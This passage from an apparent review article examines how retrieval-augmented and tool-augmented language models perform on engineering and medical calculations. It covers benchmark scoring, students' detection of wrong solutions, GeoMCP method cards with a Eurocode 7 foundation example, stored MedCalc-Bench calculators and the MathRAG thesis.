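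But penalizing right answers from memory favours CustomGPT.ai. When Do Rosario and colleagues raised the penalty to 9 points, their product overtook Google's, 0.645 to 0.588. If right answers from memory had counted as right, Google's would have stayed ahead, at about 0.70 to 0.67. The stricter rule might suit a company that needs every answer to come from its own documents better than a user who only wants a correct answer.

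### Failures with the evidence in hand

In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues examined the text that CustomGPT.ai's product had retrieved before it failed. In one third of the failures, that text contained the right answer, so a better search would not have fixed them.

According to one passage in the paper, the product declined to answer in all of these cases, but according to another, it either declined or answered wrongly. The difference matters because an engineer who gets a refusal goes back to the handbook, while a wrong number may end up in a design. The paper doesn't give the number of pilot failures, and Do Rosario and colleagues didn't repeat this check in the main test.

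In the main test, the researchers recorded only whether a product had retrieved any sources. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times to answer questions whose answers were in the documents, and it gave no citations in 258 of those cases. The researchers conclude that it declines when its search finds nothing. But the product may often leave out citations when it declines, even if its search found something.

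On the questions that the documents could answer, CustomGPT.ai's product cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and Google's had retrieved text for all of its own. Users therefore learn very little from a citation about whether an answer is right.

### Whether students notice a wrong solution

A wrong answer does less harm if the reader notices the error. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. Two of the solutions were wrong. The students had taken or were taking a course in at least one of the subjects.

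| Solution | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Electromagnetism, wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 of 38 |
| Electromagnetism, right | 26 of 38 |

The students were quite good at detecting wrong solutions, accepting them only 7.9% of the time. They more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting right solutions 21.1% of the time. Deutsch and Oca's conclusion that engineering students "do not reliably detect" wrong solutions is stronger than these results support.

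Deutsch and Oca also found that students who used AI more often made more mistakes. But in 16 of the 22 mistakes, students rejected a correct solution, so this doesn't show that frequent users are more gullible.

Students doing homework would probably catch fewer errors than those in the survey, who had to judge whether each solution was correct and so were already looking for mistakes. The survey problems also tested basic concepts, such as how forces affect motion, where a student can reason about what should happen. Nobody can check a fitted coefficient that way. In the motor questions, a student who knows that winding factors are usually close to 1 would reject 0.18, but would have no similar reason to question an index of 30 when the correct value is 6.

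The students' confidence wasn't a reliable guide either. Most were highly confident whether their judgment was right or wrong, including several of the six who accepted a wrong solution. Asking the model again might not help. Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 each of 20 mechanics questions 100 times, and on two of them it chose the same wrong option every time.

Showing the source might help, but none of these studies measured that. Deutsch and Oca showed students only an answer and a short explanation. ARIA adds numbered references to its answers, but Luo and colleagues didn't test whether students used them to find mistakes. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Friedli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 105 students about an assistant for a large calculus course. The assistant got 75.3% of 150 test questions right. Students liked that its answers matched the course materials, but still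 relied on the instructor to verify them.

A visible source would help most with copying errors, because a student who opens the cited page can see that an exponent is missing. The page won't show that the model read the wrong length from a diagram. To find out from the page that an equation doesn't apply, the student would have to read the equation's limits, which the page may not state.

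## Retrieving a checked calculation instead of a passage

When a system combines retrieval with code execution, as MedRaC does, the model still writes a new program for every question and can make a mistake each time. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found such mistakes even when the prompt contained the right formula and values.

An engineer could instead write the program once, check it against its published source and store it. The retriever then returns the program, and the model only has to choose it and fill in the values.

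### A method card

Bekele (2026), in *GeoMCP*, applies this idea to geotechnical engineering, which deals with how soil and rock support structures. GeoMCP stores each method as a "method card", a text file that an engineer can read without knowing how to program. One card covers Terzaghi's theory of bearing capacity, the pressure a foundation can put on soil before the soil gives way. It contains:

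- the variables, each with its unit and its role as an input or output
- the equations, in separate versions for different foundation shapes
- the assumptions, such as a shallow foundation with a rough base
- the limits of use, such as preliminary estimates for centrally loaded foundations
- the sources, including Terzaghi's 1943 book

RAG-EQ's entries for hypersonic flow hold much of the same information, but in RAG-EQ the language model does the calculation. In GeoMCP, a separate program called the engine reads the equations from the card, converts the inputs to the right units, calculates the result and returns every intermediate value. GeoMCP also gives the model written instructions, called skills, for classifying the problem, choosing a method and checking that the result is plausible.

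### Sizing a foundation

Bekele tested GeoMCP on an example for Eurocode 7, the European standard for geotechnical design. Bond, Schuppener and colleagues, in *Worked examples*, size a strip foundation for a four-storey building. The foundation is 21.4 m long, and its base is 1.5 m below ground, on sand with a friction angle of 38°. The task is to find the width at which the soil's resistance just equals the load. Eurocode 7 builds in safety by increasing the loads, reducing the soil's strength or both. For a width of 1.5 m, one of its permitted combinations works out like this:

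1. Load. The permanent load stays at 3,501 kN, and the variable load of 967 kN is multiplied by 1.3. With 903 kN for the foundation's own weight, the total is 5,661 kN.
2. Soil strength. Dividing tan 38° by 1.25 gives a reduced friction angle φ of 32°.
3. Bearing factors. N_q = e^(π tan φ) × tan²(45° + φ/2) = 23.2, and N_γ = 2(N_q − 1) tan φ = 27.7.
4. Resistance. ½ × 8.69 × 1.5 × 27.7 × 0.979 is about 177 kPa, where 8.69 is the sand's weight in kN/m³ and 0.979 corrects for the foundation's shape. Over 32.1 m², this comes to about 5,676 kN, just above the load.

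GeoMCP got a width of 1.497 m, compared with 1.50 m in the worked example, and matched the published widths for two other sets of safety factors just as closely. But the engine doesn't do all the arithmetic. Its function for checking a foundation takes the total from step 1 as an input, so the model apparently has to calculate that total itself for every width it tries.

The usual formula also has a term for the soil beside the foundation, which helps hold the sand underneath in place. Here it would be about 667 kPa (27.75 × 23.2 × 1.037), nearly four times the 177 kPa in step 4. Bond and colleagues list the factors for this term, but their published resistance matches the calculation only if they left it out. With the term included, the resistance would rise to about 27,000 kN, and a foundation only 0.34 m wide would pass this check. They may have omitted it as a precaution, since someone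 could later dig the soil away, but they don't say so.

Bekele must have omitted the term too, or GeoMCP would have given a much smaller width. The close match is good evidence that the engine calculates correctly, but including or omitting that one term changes the width by a factor of more than four. Human engineers also disagree about such decisions. Before a 2005 workshop, engineers across Europe solved ten Eurocode 7 examples and got widely varying answers. Scarpelli and Simpson attribute the variation to different assumptions, calculation models and readings of the standard, as well as to calculation errors.

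The engine also can't check whether an input is right. The 8.69 in step 4, inferred from the published results, is the sand's weight of 18.5 less the buoyancy of water. Using the full 18.5 would more than double the resistance, and the engine would accept either value. The worked example gives the groundwater depth as 1.5 m in its text but 2.5 m in a diagram. The request that Bekele prints includes neither the soil's weight nor its friction angle, so the demonstration doesn't test whether a model would find them.

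### Unit errors and a mislabelled card

GeoMCP prevents some unit errors. If a model enters "32 degrees", the engine converts it to radians, and if a length appears where a pressure belongs, the engine stops with an error. But it accepts plain numbers and assumes they are in the card's units. If a model entered just 32 for the friction angle, the engine would read it as 32 radians, which is equivalent to 33.5°. N_q would then be 27.6 instead of 23.2, which is 19% too high but still plausible. A dimension check wouldn't catch this error, because angles are dimensionless.

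A card can also contain the wrong formula. In the Terzaghi card that Bekele prints, N_γ is 2(N_q + 1) tan φ, and another factor, N_c, is 5.14 for soil without friction. *Bearing capacity of shallow foundations* (2024) attributes the expression for N_γ to another engineer, Vesić, and Structure magazine lists both among Vesić's formulas. Terzaghi's own N_c is 5.7, so for frictionless soil the card gives a contribution from cohesion about 10% lower than Terzaghi's theory does.

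Bekele's expression for N_γ differs from the Eurocode one in step 3 only by a plus sign, which gives 30.2 instead of 27.7 at 32°. The engine would calculate either version accurately. A readable card has the advantage that an engineer could spot the mistake, but only by comparing the card with Terzaghi's book. Bekele warns that a polished report with citations and a full calculation may discourage people from checking it.

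### Stored calculators for patient notes

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much stored calculations help. For each of MedCalc-Bench's 55 calculators, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python function from a specification retrieved from sites such as MDCalc. The software ran the function on eight training cases and sent any mistakes back to GPT-5.5, for up to four rounds of repairs. The finished functions then stayed the same for every patient.

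A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, read each patient note and filled in a form with the values the calculator needed. The function then did the calculation. The next table gives the results on 1,100 cases from a corrected version of the benchmark.

| What Qwen3-8B did | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 14.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 31.6% |
| Answered after seeing one worked example | 62.7% |
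| Answered directly, after training on the benchmark | 69.5% |
| Filled in the form for a stored function | 83.7% |
| Filled in the form, after training to do so | 86.7% |

The full system removed 57% of the errors the model made when trained to answer directly. Most of that gain depended on checking the functions. When GPT-5.5 wrote them from memory, with no specification and no repairs, accuracy was 73.3%, less than 4 points above the trained model on its own. Given the correct values, these unchecked functions were right in 74.5% of cases, compared with 94.9% for the checked ones.

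Zhong and colleagues didn't test the specification and the repairs separately. GPT-5.5 had access to the expected answers during repairs, so it could also learn the benchmark's rounding and date conventions. It could also learn mistakes if the expected answers came from a faulty calculator, as some did in the original benchmark.

### Errors that remained

The full system got 146 cases wrong. Zhong and colleagues attribute 80 of these to values that Qwen3-8B misread and 66 to the functions. But the functions failed on only 56 cases when given the correct values, so at least 10 of the 66 must have another cause, such as a value that counted as correct but reached the function in a form it couldn't handle.

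Qwen3-8B filled in 97.5% of the values correctly. Each calculator needs about six values, so if the mistakes were independent, all the values would be right in about 86% of cases. One note described a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who was taking atorvastatin, a drug for high cholesterol. The model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol, so the calculator counted two risk factors instead of three and gave a HEART score of 4 instead of 5.

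A mistake in a function is more systematic than a mistake in a model's own calculation. One function, which converts a dose of one steroid into the equivalent dose of another, looked for "cortisone" in the drug's name before "hydrocortisone". Because the longer word contains the shorter one, it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone. For one patient it returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of 6.03 mg, and it would make the same mistake for every patient taking hydrocortisone. When a model redoes the calculation each time, its answers may disagree with one another, which can alert someone to a problem. But correcting the function once would fix the mistake for everyone.

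Eight random test cases can easily miss a mistake like this. If a rule matters in 5% of cases, there is a 66% chance that none of the eight involves it. An expert who knows the rules could choose test cases that cover each one.

### Finding the right formula and choosing another

MedCalc-Bench questions usually name the calculator, and Zhong and colleagues had a function for every calculator. In *MathRAG*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Morelli tested a harder case, where the model has to choose from formulas that software extracted.

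The software converted physics and chemistry formula sheets into text. A language model then extracted each formula with a description, its variables and a Python version. These went into a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them, which held 176 formulas and 39 constants. Nobody corrected it by hand. For each question, the software retrieved five formulas and showed the model three. The model chose one, the software turned it into a function, and the model supplied the numbers.

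Morelli wrote questions for 60 of the formulas and had a language model produce ten variants of each, 600 in total. The next table shows the outcomes.

| Outcome | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Right formula, right answer | 127 | 41 |
| Right formula, wrong answer | 63 | 54 |
| Wrong formula | 86 | 125 |
| No function built | 20 | 77 |
| Not recognized as a calculation | 4 | 3 |

Only 28% of the answers were right. According to Morelli, the search found the right formula for 562 of the 600 questions, but the model used it for only 285. Some of the right formulas may have been among the two that the model didn't see. Chemistry was harder partly because its sheet had many similar formulas, such as several for changes in entropy under different conditions. Fuller descriptions of when each formula applies might help, but the software could extract only what the sheet contained.

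Even with the right formula, 41% of the answers were wrong. The computer did the arithmetic, so either the model supplied the wrong numbers or the extraction had damaged the formula. Morelli doesn't report how often each happened.

MathRAG's functions also take plain numbers without checking units. In one of Morelli's examples, the problem is to find the speed of an object moving in a circle of radius 2 cm at 5 radians per second. The formula multiplies the two values, so a model that enters 2 for the radius gets 10. That is correct in centimetres per second but 100 times too high if the stored unit is metres per second.

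### Problems with no stored method

If a formula sheet gives the current in a circuit as voltage divided by resistance, MathRAG can use it to find a current. But it has no step for rearranging the formula to find a voltage, so someone would have to store the rearranged version too. GeoMCP can solve some equations by repeated calculation, but Bekele limits it to methods that an engineer can write as a set of formulas. It couldn't, for example, replace a detailed computer simulation of the ground.

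Ordinary RAG is more flexible because a model can rearrange a retrieved equation or combine it with one it remembers, but that flexibility also lets the model distort the equation. MathRAG blocks a direct answer to a calculation question until a function has run, although it falls back on an ordinary answer if it reaches its step limit. The model had chosen the right formula for all 168 questions it answered correctly.

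### No direct comparison with ordinary RAG

None of these three studies tested the same model with the same formulas both as text and as functions, so none shows that stored calculations work better than ordinary RAG.

Bekele describes GeoMCP and checks its arithmetic, but doesn't name the model that used it, report how often a model chose the right card or compare GeoMCP with a model that had no cards. Ordinary RAG may be hard to improve on for routine problems, since GPT-4 with ordinary RAG got 95% of undergraduate geotechnical quiz questions right, according to Fan, Liu and Chen (2025) in *Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications*.

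Morelli concludes that MathRAG is more reliable than a language model alone but reports no results for a model alone. One of the questions asks for the average velocity of an object that travels 200 metres in 5 seconds. Even a small model can probably answer that without a formula sheet, so MathRAG may have made its model worse.

Zhong and colleagues compared their system with the same small model working without functions, but they didn't put the retrieved specifications in that model's prompt. The closest evidence is Krohn-Grimberghe's supplied-formula test, where GLM-4.6V got 82% right with the specification as text, about 5 points below the stored functions. The models differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the functions alone. Zhong and colleagues also cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which calculated in Python and had no stored calculators. Their own system got only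 about five more of the 1,100 cases right.

Stored functions may therefore help small models most. When given functions that a stronger model had written in advance, Qwen3-8B roughly matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. It took about 2.6 seconds per note on two consumer graphics cards, so a hospital could run it without sending patient notes to an outside company.
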